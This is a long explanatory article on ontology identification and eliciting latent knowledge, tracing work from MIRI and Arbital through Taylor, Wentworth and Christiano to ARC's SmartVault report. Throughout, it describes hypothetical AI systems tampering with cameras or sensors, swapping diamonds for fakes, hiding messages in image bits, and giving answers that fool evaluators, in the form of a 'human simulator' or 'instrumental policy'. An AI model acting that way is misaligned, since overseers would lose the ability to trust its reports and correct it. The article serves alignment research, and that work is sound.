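Arbital suggests restricting hypotheses to a language that people can read, which it calls a transparent prior. The language could still be general enough to explain any computable series of observations. One simple candidate is the dynamic Bayes net, a Bayes net that repeats at each time step. Its arrows represent causes, so a utility function could refer to "the cause of this picture", a phrase that has no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. With a richer language, the hope is that the best explanation of the world would already include diamond in its list of categories, and that programmers would know how to search that list.

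A general language can also describe a computer, so the simplest dynamic Bayes net for our world might be one that simulates some other program, as Arbital concedes. The diamonds would then be hidden inside that program. If an ordinary program can describe the world in $n$ bits, the readable language can simulate it in at most $n+c$ bits, where $c$ is the length of a description of a computer that runs the program. A readable description would be chosen over the simulation only if it were shorter. The designers could forbid such simulations by making the language less general, but then it might not be able to describe the real world, as happened with AIXI-atomic.

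Another proposal is to give the agent a world model with several levels and define the goal at a high level. "Diamond" could then keep its meaning even if the lower-level description changed from atoms to protons and electrons. MIRI observed that people seem to reason outwards from the middle levels, starting with people and rocks and later learning about atoms, without ever being certain that they have reached the bottom. Soares and Fallenstein listed building such models from sensory data as a separate open problem. According to Arbital, there was no known proposal for how to do probability theory with these models, even with unlimited computing power. Even a two-level theory would have been major progress by Arbital's standard, if it let the agent leave most of the lower level unspecified and learn both levels from evidence.

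A utility function could also search the model for something that fits a description. Arbital's example describes carbon as a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. In diamond, each carbon is bonded to four others in a tetrahedral arrangement. A program with this description would not need the diamond category's number, and it could search again whenever the model changed. Like Hibbard's 2011 idea of describing a variable and letting the agent find it, this approach requires someone to guess how the model will represent the thing. The description would fail on a simpler model that treated diamond as a hard, clear solid with no internal parts.

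Programmers could instead show the agent pictures of diamonds and define diamond as whatever caused them. One advantage is that the pictures stay the same when the agent's model changes. Soares suggested that the system could use its ordinary methods of inference to work out what the programmers had labelled, and do so again whenever it found a better model. He thought this was promising, but that the ideas needed to state it formally were still missing. One obstacle is that a picture has many causes, including the light that entered the camera, the diamond, and the underground pressure that formed the diamond. Arbital also describes an attack, which it credits to Christiano, in which a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of an AI with the same inputs as the original. An AI that could not tell whether it was one of the copies might conclude that the most probable cause of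 its pictures was whatever the superintelligence had chosen.

When several candidates fit, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of pursuing a mixture of all of them. The agent must then be able to identify its programmers. If its goal describes them as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to find anyone to ask. If the goal defines their answers as whatever arrives through a particular camera or keyboard, the agent again has a goal about its inputs. The agent must also know which questions are worth asking. Soares imagines a system that learns values from examples and asks about wind patterns in its first week, differences in elevation in its second, and whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

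The programmers could instead inspect the model themselves, repeating the inspection after every important change. Arbital says this might work for an AI that runs on known algorithms and can't rewrite itself, if its representation changes slowly enough for people to follow. Arbital therefore calls ontology identification one of the problems that builders are more likely to avoid in practice.

### Assumptions, objections and unfinished work

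The thought experiments gave the agent unlimited computing power. A reader of MIRI's post argued that this draws attention to the wrong question. AIXI can replace all its high-level descriptions with one detailed model, so it makes sense to ask what happens when that model contains no carbon atoms. A real system would switch between models as needed and never have a single true one. For such a system, the task would be to keep "carbon" in the coarser model linked to the right arrangement of particles in the detailed one. The reader thought that AI developers would have to solve this anyway to build a capable system. That may be true of links that improve prediction, but it is less clear for carbon-14, since a system can predict the isotope's behaviour perfectly without deciding whether it belongs in a diamond.

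The work also assumed that designers would know the agent's hypothesis space. MIRI's later *Embedded World-Models* points out that AIXI's success depends on assuming that the real world is among its hypotheses. The designers of AIXI-atomic wrongly made that assumption.

The strongest objection was to the assumption that someone writes the goal separately and then attaches it to the model. In an unsigned comment on Arbital's article, one critic argued that serious proposals define behaviour through perceptions and learning, and that whatever process first taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under a new theory of physics. In a second comment six months later, the critic reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently. The critic also called the whole problem an artifact of the diamond example, which tempts people to specify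 a model of the world by hand and say what diamond is in it. When pressed, people at MIRI had offered a subtler justification that the critic had not seen in print.

The objection is a good argument against writing the goal by hand, but a weaker argument that the difficulty goes away, because a system that learns what "diamond" means from pictures might learn to recognise pictures of diamonds rather than diamonds. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but finds this a strange way to attack it. A commenter on *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, a post about learning human values from behaviour, had a related doubt about priorities. They expected any credible method for inferring people's goals to deal with ontology identification along the way, and did not see how solving ontology identification would help to infer goals.

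An Arbital article outlined a series of toy problems that someone could have tried. In the simplest, an agent learns a dynamic Bayes net of a small environment, and its goal concerns the cause of the cause of what it sees. A program has to find that variable in the learned net so that the agent can act on it. Harder versions add information that changes the net, and then environments with several equally good models. The article solved none of these problems. In mid-2015, MIRI's research team had three people, and ontology identification was one of several problems on their list.

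Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, found little literature on the subject and called the existing discussion superficial. Pärnpuu argued that "ontology identification" covers several problems that need different methods. Some are about the level of detail, as when subatomic particles replace atoms. Others are about context, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another, although the model describes the gesture equally well in both. Pärnpuu also noted that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers could still adjust existing systems, including neural networks, by hand.

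In the discussion under MIRI's post, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an advanced AI builds its model of the world. Soares expected the programmer to describe a method that reliably produces multi-level models, and thought researchers still lacked the tools for it. Soares also asked a reader who favoured neural networks whether they expected the programmer to say instead, "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". In that case, the programmer would not know where the model represented atoms, and would have no readable set of hypotheses in which to define a goal.

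## 2016 to 2021: restating the problem for trained models

MIRI's second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), was for systems that learn from data. Its lead author, Jessica Taylor, explained in a MIRI talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the premise that future general AI could plausibly have much in common with the machine learning of the day. The agenda builds on the one by Soares and Fallenstein and lists eight topics. Two of them cover parts of ontology identification, though none has that name. "Generalizable environmental goals" is about training a system to pursue goals in the world instead of goals about its sensors. "Informed oversight" is about training a system to help people judge what it has done.

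### A sandwich instead of a diamond

In the agenda's example, the environmental goal is to put food in a room. People place objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings as good or bad, without defining food. A system that fools the camera, the scale and the people fits these labels as well as one that puts food in the room.

Taylor and colleagues assume that the system has already learned a world model with a very large set of states. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the programmers note which state $G$ the system thinks the world is in. They then need a function $\phi$ that summarises each state as a short list of numbers. Utility is higher the closer a state's summary is to that of $G$:

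$$U(s)=-\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(G)\rVert$$

De Blanc's $\phi$ translated new states into old ones. Here there is no old model, only an example, and $\phi$ summarizes each state. The result depends on which differences between states the summary keeps. The proposal is to choose $\phi$ so that a simple function of the summary predicts future observations well. If the system puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, the readings match those from a real sandwich. But moving the camera would reveal the paper, so the two states should get different summaries.

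The system could instead unplug its sensors and connect itself to a delusion box that imitates the room with the sandwich, whatever the system does next. No future observation would then distinguish the simulation from the real sandwich, so $\phi$ may treat the two states as the same. Taylor and colleagues suggest also considering the state just before the system entered the simulation. The system could still have looked at the real room then, so $\phi$ should summarize that state differently from the sandwich state. If the programmers forbid large jumps in $\phi$, the summary of the simulated state must stay close to that of the earlier state, and therefore far from that of the sandwich state.

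This helps only for a while. If $\phi$ can move by at most 1 per step and the earlier state is 10 away from the sandwich state, the system is still at least 9 away when it enters the simulation, but $\phi$ could drift the rest of the way to the sandwich state over the next nine steps. Taylor and colleagues thought the approach worth exploring but had not formalised or tested it.

In this version of the problem, the AI has a single learned model instead of AIXI's infinite set of programs, and labeled examples specify the goal instead of a definition of diamond. The labels can be ambiguous, as in a parable the agenda retells about a network trained to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so it learned to measure brightness. A more careful learner would keep every hypothesis that fits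 the labels and ask a person when the hypotheses disagree, for instance about an American tank in sunshine. The known guarantees for this method hold only if one of the hypotheses is correct, the same assumption that the designers of AIXI-atomic wrongly made. Efficient algorithms for the method also existed only for simple sets of hypotheses.

### Asking for a report

The example used to explain informed oversight is a system that writes novels and learns from a person's ratings. The system might copy an existing novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. The rater would notice the copying if they compared the two books, but they don't know which book to compare. Even a rater cleverer than the system could miss it, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect.

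Taylor and colleagues took up Christiano's suggestion that the system should produce a report along with each action. For a novel, the report could list the works it draws on. Training would reward an informative report even if the report lowered the novel's rating. Taylor and colleagues did not know what form a report should take in general. A list of books would expose plagiarism, but it would not expose a message that an image generator had hidden in the least significant bits of its pictures.

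In this version, people try to train the system to tell them what they need to know, instead of searching its world model for a concept. The novel is a fairly easy case because the reader can check the list by looking up the books.

### Facts that nobody can check

In 2020 Christiano turned to facts that people cannot check even after being told them, which he called inaccessible information. Suppose a network predicts what Alice will say next. Its trainers can check the predictions against what she says. The network may predict well because it represents her thoughts, but the trainers have no such way to check a statement about what she is thinking.

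Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it using other accessible facts, or if the simplest model that supplies accessible facts happens to supply it too. A model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next year correctly, though Christiano did not want to rely on this. All other facts are inaccessible. Latent variables can be accessible. For example, the diamond's owner can't see the real diamond on camera, but may be able to walk into the room and look.

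Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) imagines a society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. The society trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network predicts later positions very accurately. Anyone can check these predictions by looking at the sky. The network may have learned something equivalent to gravity, but its predictions alone don't describe it.

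The trainers could reward correct answers where they can check, and plausible, consistent answers where they can't. Christiano's main worry was that training would then produce what he called the instrumental policy, which gives whichever answer will score best. A capable network has already learned a lot about its trainers, so this policy needs little added complexity. To answer honestly about Alice, the network would also need a way to turn its representation of her thoughts into words. Honesty does take less computation, because the instrumental policy must work out what is true and then also decide what to say. But Christiano could not see how to use this difference without giving up the preference for simple models, which makes training work well.

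This version has no explicit utility function, but people still need inaccessible facts to choose between plans. Christiano compares the danger to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. Such a company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill. People will be at a disadvantage if an AI can learn to pursue a measurable goal using everything it knows, while they can direct their own AIs only by what they can check.

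### When features come apart

Stuart Armstrong approached the problem through changes in the features a model uses. His model splintering formalism (2020) defines a model by a set of features, a set of environments and a probability distribution. It is meant to describe the move from one imperfect model to another, neither of which has to be the true physics. Model splintering occurs when features that work in one model break down in the next. A reward function written in terms of those features may then stop making sense, and someone has to decide how to extend it.

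Suppose an AI gets more reward when a worldwide network of detectors measures less carbon dioxide. While the detectors work, low readings occur when carbon dioxide levels are low, so the data are consistent with a reward for either one. If the AI tampers with the detectors, the readings can be low while carbon dioxide levels remain high.

In this case, there is no moment of crisis. De Blanc's temperature function lost its input when the agent changed its physics, so the failure would be hard to miss. The carbon dioxide reward keeps producing numbers after the tampering, and they look better than before. Machine-learning researchers already knew a similar difficulty as underspecification, where several models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data. Data alone may not settle how to extend the reward, just as it may not settle whether carbon-14 counts as carbon.

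### Values that depend on a human's world model

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats the old ontology as the human's rather than the machine's. It models a human as an agent that maximises the expected value of $u(X)$, where $X$ represents the variables in the human's own world model. Most of these variables are latent. For example, someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. Their utility depends on whether this is true, not on how likely they think it is.

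Some of the variables that human values depend on may not correspond to anything real. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for them. If the AI adopts the human's world model, it will inherit that model's mistakes and predict badly, but if it uses a better model, it may have no variable to which the human's values apply. Jacob Steinhardt had warned that an AI's estimate of human values could go wrong if designers specified the AI's model badly. Wentworth thinks the problem is harder because the values are defined in the human's model, which designers can't choose.

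An AI might try to learn what people value by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People would give low ranks to worlds where mass graves were in the news, but would often miss killings that the pictures didn't show. The AI could conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions directly doesn't avoid the problem, since they must predict the results using their own models of the world. Wentworth points out that premodern thinkers' models might have had no way to represent genetic engineering.

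Wentworth drops the 2014 assumption that the programmers know exactly what they mean by "diamond". In his version the two models exist side by side, so there is no moment of change. The problem still closely resembles de Blanc's, as a reviewer of the post noted, but Wentworth reached it differently. He took the name from posts by Abram Demski and traces the idea to reading about the economics of firms, where it can be impossible to tell even afterwards who made a mistake. One of his examples is a customer who pays to have their name engraved on a departing spacecraft and cares whether it is really there, though they may never know.

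The reviewer's main criticism was that people learn, so their world model is better seen as a starting point that covers many possible worlds. That would explain how people can keep their values after discovering that their model was wrong, but someone still has to specify how those values apply in each possible world. Wentworth was more hopeful about concepts such as "tree". Trees form a repeated pattern that helps with prediction, so even an alien should notice it. He later developed this idea into the theory of natural abstractions.

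Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several issues in Wentworth's post and considers ontology mismatch the main one. Demski's example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition, while many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI that understands all these links but has no variable for depression should not settle for convincing people that depression has been cured, or fall back on people's cruder model.

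Wentworth proposed looking for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objected that there might be no good translation, in which case the AI should recognise this instead of using the best available one. He proposed that the AI use models that people have reason to believe track the things they care about. The aim is for the AI's estimate to correlate with the truth, as people understand it. Aiming for correlation with people's own estimate would reward the AI for fooling them. People already trust a leading psychiatrist's judgement of depression over their own, so they could in principle trust an AI's. But this approach depends on their reasons for trusting the AI, which could also be mistaken.

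### Honest answers across two world models

Christiano returned to the subject with a simple training strategy in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). People write answers to questions, keep the ones they are most confident about, and train a model on those. He reported that many optimists in machine learning expect a smart enough model to generalise from this training to honest answers. Many alignment researchers doubted that the approach could work. Christiano wanted to find the simplest case in which it fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

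A model that predicts what people would answer fits the same training data as one that answers honestly, and it may be simpler. In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes $N$ bits to describe. Rules for translating it honestly into language take another 10,000 bits, while rules for predicting human answers take only 1,000 because the world model already describes people. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the model that predicts human answers.

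Christiano's proposed remedy was to learn both sets of rules first, along with half of the world model, but without the facts about how people answer questions. Training would then fill in the rest on the condition that both sets gave the same answers to trusted questions. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ ways of filling in the people makes them use language correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits:

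$$\left(\tfrac{N}{2}+11{,}000\right)+\left(\tfrac{N}{2}-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000$$

The total is now the same as for the model that only predicts human answers. This is at best a tie, so the trainers would still need examples in which ordinary human answers are wrong and a more careful process has found the right ones. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), a follow-up done with Christiano, identified many problems with the proposal and patched some of them.

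Christiano (2021), in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, then described a case that this remedy did not seem to cover. A human's world model has a set of possible histories $S$, probabilities $P$ for them, and a function $O$ that gives the video each history would produce. The AI's model has its own versions, $S'$, $P'$ and $O'$. The human might think in terms of whole objects while the AI tracks small parts that join and separate. A map $c$ turns the AI's histories into human ones, and a function called Answer converts beliefs about human histories into words. Given a question $q$ and a video $\omega$, there are two ways to reply:

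$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\,c(P'(s'\mid O'(s')=\omega))\big)$$

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\,P(s\mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

IntendedAnswer uses the AI's model to compute what happened, then translates the result. HumanAnswer computes what a human would conclude from the same video. If someone has hacked the camera to show a cat in an empty room, and the AI's model represents the hack, IntendedAnswer reports the hack and HumanAnswer reports a cat. The map $c$ may be very complicated, and HumanAnswer doesn't need it, so training may be more likely to produce HumanAnswer. De Blanc's search made the same mistake as HumanAnswer in the guarded room, when it translated a perfect fake as a real diamond.

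Christiano links the post to earlier work on ontological crises, ontology identification and model splintering, but is less worried than earlier researchers were about things for which people have no concept. Suppose an AI's plan involves tiny machines that the human model leaves out. Christiano tentatively thinks that the machines can do harm only through effects that people understand, such as a change in people's decisions, and that an honest system could report those effects. Observations can still mislead a human who has every concept needed to understand the truth.

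One way to rule out HumanAnswer might be to require similar translations for similar situations. HumanAnswer translates a perfect hack as a cat, but a slightly flawed hack as a hack. Christiano found the idea appealing but could not define "similar" for the states of a learned model without relying on the human's interpretation again. Another option is to penalise vague answers, since HumanAnswer has to allow for every history that fits the video. A model could avoid the penalty by giving whichever precise answer people would rate highest.

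In this version of the problem, questions in ordinary language replace the goal, and the AI's model no longer has to change or belong to an agent. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues replaced this post with their report on eliciting latent knowledge. The report calls a system that gives the intended answer a direct translator, and one that gives the answer a human would give a human simulator.

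## December 2021: the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The report on eliciting latent knowledge was the first from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of aligning AI. Its announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and calls this closely related to ontology identification. The report's main example uses the ordinary question of whether a diamond is still in a room, and the world model belongs to a trained predictor.

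### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop very sophisticated robberies if someone operates it correctly. The owner can watch the diamond on camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video that would follow. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search program looks for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

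People can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are too complicated, so people judge those only by the predicted video. As in the guarded room, the search may then choose a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera, because people would rate its video highest.

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. It correctly predicted the video after the camera had stopped showing the room, and it could hardly have done so without representing what happened to the camera. If people could ask it whether the video shows what is really in the room, they could reject every plan for which the answer was no, without needing to understand how the tampering worked.

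To get such answers, the designers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that takes the predictor's internal state and a question and outputs an answer. They first try training the reporter only on answers people are sure about, a simple strategy Christiano had described earlier that year. For example, they could let a weak AI operate the building, so that any tampering is obvious to the people who label the videos.

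### Two reporters with the same score

To work out what this training might produce, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor does inference in a Bayes net. One node is the action sequence, two more are the first and second parts of the video, and the others could represent anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the actions and the first part of the video, computes the probabilities of the other nodes, and outputs its forecast of the second part. The people who label the data use a different Bayes net. They see the actions and both parts of the video, infer the remaining nodes in their net, and use them to answer questions.

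In these terms, the direct translator computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, then makes the inference a person would make from them. In the earlier example of the guarded room, a person who saw a diamond on camera assigned a 99.4 percent probability to the real one being there. Suppose the predictor infers that a photograph covers the lens and a thief is on the way, and assigns only a 2 percent probability to the diamond being there. The direct translator will answer 2 percent and the human simulator 99.4 percent.

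As with Christiano's IntendedAnswer and HumanAnswer, both reporters answer the training questions correctly, so they have the same loss, and the loss does not steer gradient descent toward either one. If training produces a human simulator, the search will again favour plans that fool people.

Mistaken labels make matters worse, because the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers that contradict the labels. Yudkowsky had emphasised this problem more than Christiano and colleagues, who set it aside because they see several ways to reduce it. Trainers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and an AI critic could point out how those people might be wrong. Trainers could also look for the few examples that cause training to favour the human simulator, then recheck or discard them. Christiano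 and colleagues start from the case of perfect labels, because even then the two reporters would score equally well.

They also give a fully specified version set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor models the individual cells. People in this world see only counts of live cells over large areas, and they explain the counts with a short list of objects. One of these, type D, has size 5 and moves diagonally. The direct translator answers whether there is a D at some location by adding up the probability of every history of the grid in which the right pattern of cells is there. The human simulator works out the counts and reports what a person would infer from them, so it would report a D even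 if some other pattern had produced the same counts.

The example also shows how the direct translator can become more complicated than the human simulator, as Christiano had feared. The direct translator has to store the whole pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The rules people use to predict how objects behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator can be shorter if the objects are large enough.

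Friedl and colleagues point out that the report does not specify for whom the knowledge is "latent". They take it to mean latent for whoever asks the question, which fits all of the report's examples. Researchers still use the distinction between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies it to language models whose internal features may track the truth while training optimises their outputs for what an evaluator can currently observe. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling the model which kind it faces, and then asking for the output an ideal evaluator would want.

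### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter the strategy should find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might find instead. The builder can object that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a post about the method, says it is to some extent the ordinary method of philosophy, and favors viewing it as a cooperative game because AI safety researchers on both sides want the same thing.

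The breaker does not have to show that a failure is likely. Christiano had defended this standard in *My research methodology* (2021). Most ways of preventing an AI from deceiving people depend on what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work regardless of these facts, because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little time to find another. It is also quicker to think of one way an idea could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. For ELK, he gave about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

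One objection is that no trained network works by tidy inference in a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues agree, but they see no reason why a reporter that works on messy networks should have to fail on a tidy one. The Bayes net is therefore a fair test of a method that is supposed to work on every network, but a weaker test of one that relies on some feature of real networks, such as individual units that are easy to interpret. Christiano replies that a messier network is more likely to have any given convenient property in *some* parts, but less likely to have it in *every* part. Still, requiring a method to handle the Bayes net can rule out one that would have worked on every network anyone actually builds.

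A solution must leave the predictor about as accurate as before and must not use much more computation. When someone asks it a question, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "know". They rely on signs that together make a strong case:

- The question is about something concrete in the world, and the model can predict how people use the relevant words.
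- Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question.
- The model makes better predictions because that feature tracks the fact.

The last of these excludes the perfect fake covered by Everitt and colleagues' point about training, because a predictor that never needed to detect the fake would have no unreported information about it.

### Narrow questions

The breaker also needs a case where the reporter is unambiguously wrong. A thief who swaps the diamond for a fake and takes the real one has clearly removed it. If someone replaces its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, it is less clear whether the diamond is still there, so a wrong answer would not count as a failure. Christiano and colleagues call this restricted problem narrow elicitation. A narrow reporter does not have to decide whether carbon-14 belongs in a diamond, or explain concepts that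 people lack.

It does have to distinguish the ordinary explanation of what people see from other explanations of the same sight. Suppose a chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. An AI that models the world as constantly changing fields may not represent the chair as one lasting object, but it should still answer that the chair is the same one. If someone has swapped the chair for a carefully chosen copy, answering that nothing has happened to it would be clearly wrong.

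The requirement covers only what people can model. When Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven, she expects no explanation beyond chance, so the reporter may answer "chance" even if tiny machines in Bob's neurons made him say it. But if Bob says that the capital of France is Paris, and a machine that has replaced part of his brain produced the answer, the reporter would be wrong to say that he gave it because he learned it at school.

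Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Each person would only have to judge whom to trust with the next decision, usually themselves a day later. After many such steps, the people making the decision would understand things that nobody understands now.

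This plan can miss manipulation that nobody notices. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their time to making paperclips. The person finds nothing wrong when they look back at how they reached the decision, and narrow elicitation would not flag the advertisement. Christiano and colleagues hope to catch such cases by considering what the person would have thought if they had seen a different advertisement. After any of the others they could just as easily have seen, they would almost certainly have thought that devoting their time to paperclips was a bad idea. But this requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which may be an open problem even if ELK is solved.

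### Better labels

Trainers could break the tie between the two reporters by finding cases that would fool the people watching but for which someone knows the truth. For example, a trusted person could operate the SmartVault, try to fool the others, and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates the observer will give the wrong answer, while the direct translator will give the right one.

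The breaker replies with a better human simulator, which uses the same human Bayes net but checks for all hundred weaknesses. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will look normal, it must have detected the operator's trick, so this reporter can detect it too. If the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The training data therefore no longer favours the direct translator. After training, the AI might exploit a fact about transistors, unknown to any human, to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocent. The improved human simulator would miss this attack because nothing in the human net describes it.

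The builder's next proposal is to teach people the missing physics. AI assistants could speed up science so that the operators' knowledge keeps pace with the predictor's. One way to train such assistants is debate, in which AIs argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Another is amplification, in which people work with AI assistants on tasks broken into smaller ones. Both aim to reduce a hard task to steps that people can check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that this works perfectly.

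They object that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than anything resembling science. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could require far more resources to train. They want a solution that requires only slightly more than training the predictor alone. Within that limit, people might never learn what the predictor has learned, and the best available human simulator would still miss some attacks.

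*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) objects that this is the report's only argument against debate and amplification ("IDA" in the title), and that it is an odd one for the SmartVault, since someone with a diamond that valuable could presumably pay for extra computation. The post suggests that the real concern is competition outside the story. The report supports this reading, because Christiano and colleagues want to remove the economic incentive to use powerful systems that people do not understand, and a safe method that costs many times more would leave that incentive in place. But the argument shows only that debate and amplification might be too expensive, not that they would give wrong answers if someone paid for them.

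### Letting people adopt the predictor's knowledge

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could try to use what it finds. Imitative generalization is a proposal for doing this. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021). Every husky in a labelled set of photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in a second, unlabelled set are on grass. A network trained on the first set may learn to label as a husky any picture with a lot of white in its lower half.

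Imitative generalization instead searches for written instructions $z$ that people find plausible and that help them give the right labels. It looks for the $z$ that maximises

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i\log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$$

where $P_H(z)$ is the probability people give to the instructions before seeing any data, and $P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ is the probability they give to label $y_i$ for photograph $x_i$ if they accept the instructions. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with a white lower half" fit the first set equally well. People find the description of the dog far more plausible, so it has the higher score, and they can then use it to label the huskies on grass. Because the search needs far more judgements than people could make, networks trained to imitate their judgements supply most of them.

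Instructions that contained everything a vision network has learned would be extremely long. Barnes suggests that $z$ could instead be a neural network with notes about what its parts detect. The notes might be wrong without affecting how well the network does on the first set, for example if someone labelled the snow detector "husky". Barnes hopes that people would find such a network implausible once they saw that snow alone could set off its "husky" detector. But it is not clear what kind of notes would let people understand a computation well enough to use everything in it.

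In the SmartVault example, the search would be for the change $z$ to the human Bayes net that makes people best at predicting the video. Ideally, this change would add an account of transistors without changing what nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" mean. People could then correctly label the attack on the computer's memory.

But the net that predicts best may contain none of the familiar nodes. Christiano and colleagues call this ontology mismatch. The search might instead keep the nodes but change their meanings, which could be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a net could predict every frame of the video but might not be able to tell whether the diamond was in the room.

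The formula shows why the search might leave "diamond" out, as Christiano had explained in *My research methodology*. Suppose the new model describes the world atom by atom, and the video can be read directly from the atoms. Adding a statement about which atoms make up the diamond would not improve the prediction of any frame, so the sum would stay the same, but it would make $z$ less probable in advance. If people give that statement a probability of one in a thousand, the score falls by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, so the search ranks the model without the statement higher.

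Christiano then found a contradiction in this story. The computer running the model is part of the world and cannot simulate itself atom by atom, so a real AI would have to use some higher-level descriptions. The problem remains as long as those descriptions are unfamiliar to people, so he kept a revised version of the story.

People may still make progress at this point by examining the new model. Christiano and colleagues compare the situation to receiving the program that runs our universe from the aliens who wrote it. Civilisation might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but finding the parts that correspond to familiar things might take only a few years, and the right correspondence might be obvious once found. But Christiano and colleagues want to describe how people would recognise the right correspondence in any model, and they cannot. If people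 search for a reporter by checking its answers against their own, they may end up with a human simulator again. Christiano and colleagues also considered rules that penalise the human simulator for how it computes its answers, but found possible counterexamples to those too.

### Ontology identification as a special case

Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor works by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the remaining task is to find the correspondence. They describe several ways the two models could differ. An AI might think in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects and fluids, which is the kind of mismatch de Blanc and MIRI discussed. Christiano and colleagues consider this picture useful but unlikely. An AI might also predict the distant future using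 principles of sociology that don't refer to any individual person's beliefs.

They worry most about mismatches too messy for either description, and give large language models as an example. Researchers who look inside one recognise some of its structures and computations but not many others. The model might use mostly human concepts that researchers have yet to find. It might also do part of its work in ways that have no short explanation, and this part could grow as models improve.

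Christiano and colleagues see learned optimization as the other main difficulty in ELK. This is when the predictor runs a search or a learning process, such as training a small model to simulate some objects faster. That inner model could also contain knowledge that people want, so the reporter would have to solve ELK a second time, inside the predictor. The reporter might instead learn to train an inner reporter that gives the answers people would give. They tentatively suggest that the outer reporter could locate the inner model and show it to people, who would then apply their ELK solution to it directly.

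They chose to study ontology identification first because any solution for learned optimization would probably build on it. They did not see the two problems as cleanly separate, and were sceptical of research that assumed one was solved in order to work on the other. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

### Comparison with earlier work

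Christiano and colleagues say that readers who find ELK important should give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who were interested in the problem long before Christiano's group was. The group considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". After talking to other researchers, including some at MIRI, they decided that the focus had changed enough to justify a new name, and they wanted one that would mean more to people in machine learning. They regard Wentworth's pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification. They leave out Armstrong's model splintering because it is the problem of taking a translation that already handles the clear cases and extending it to the others.

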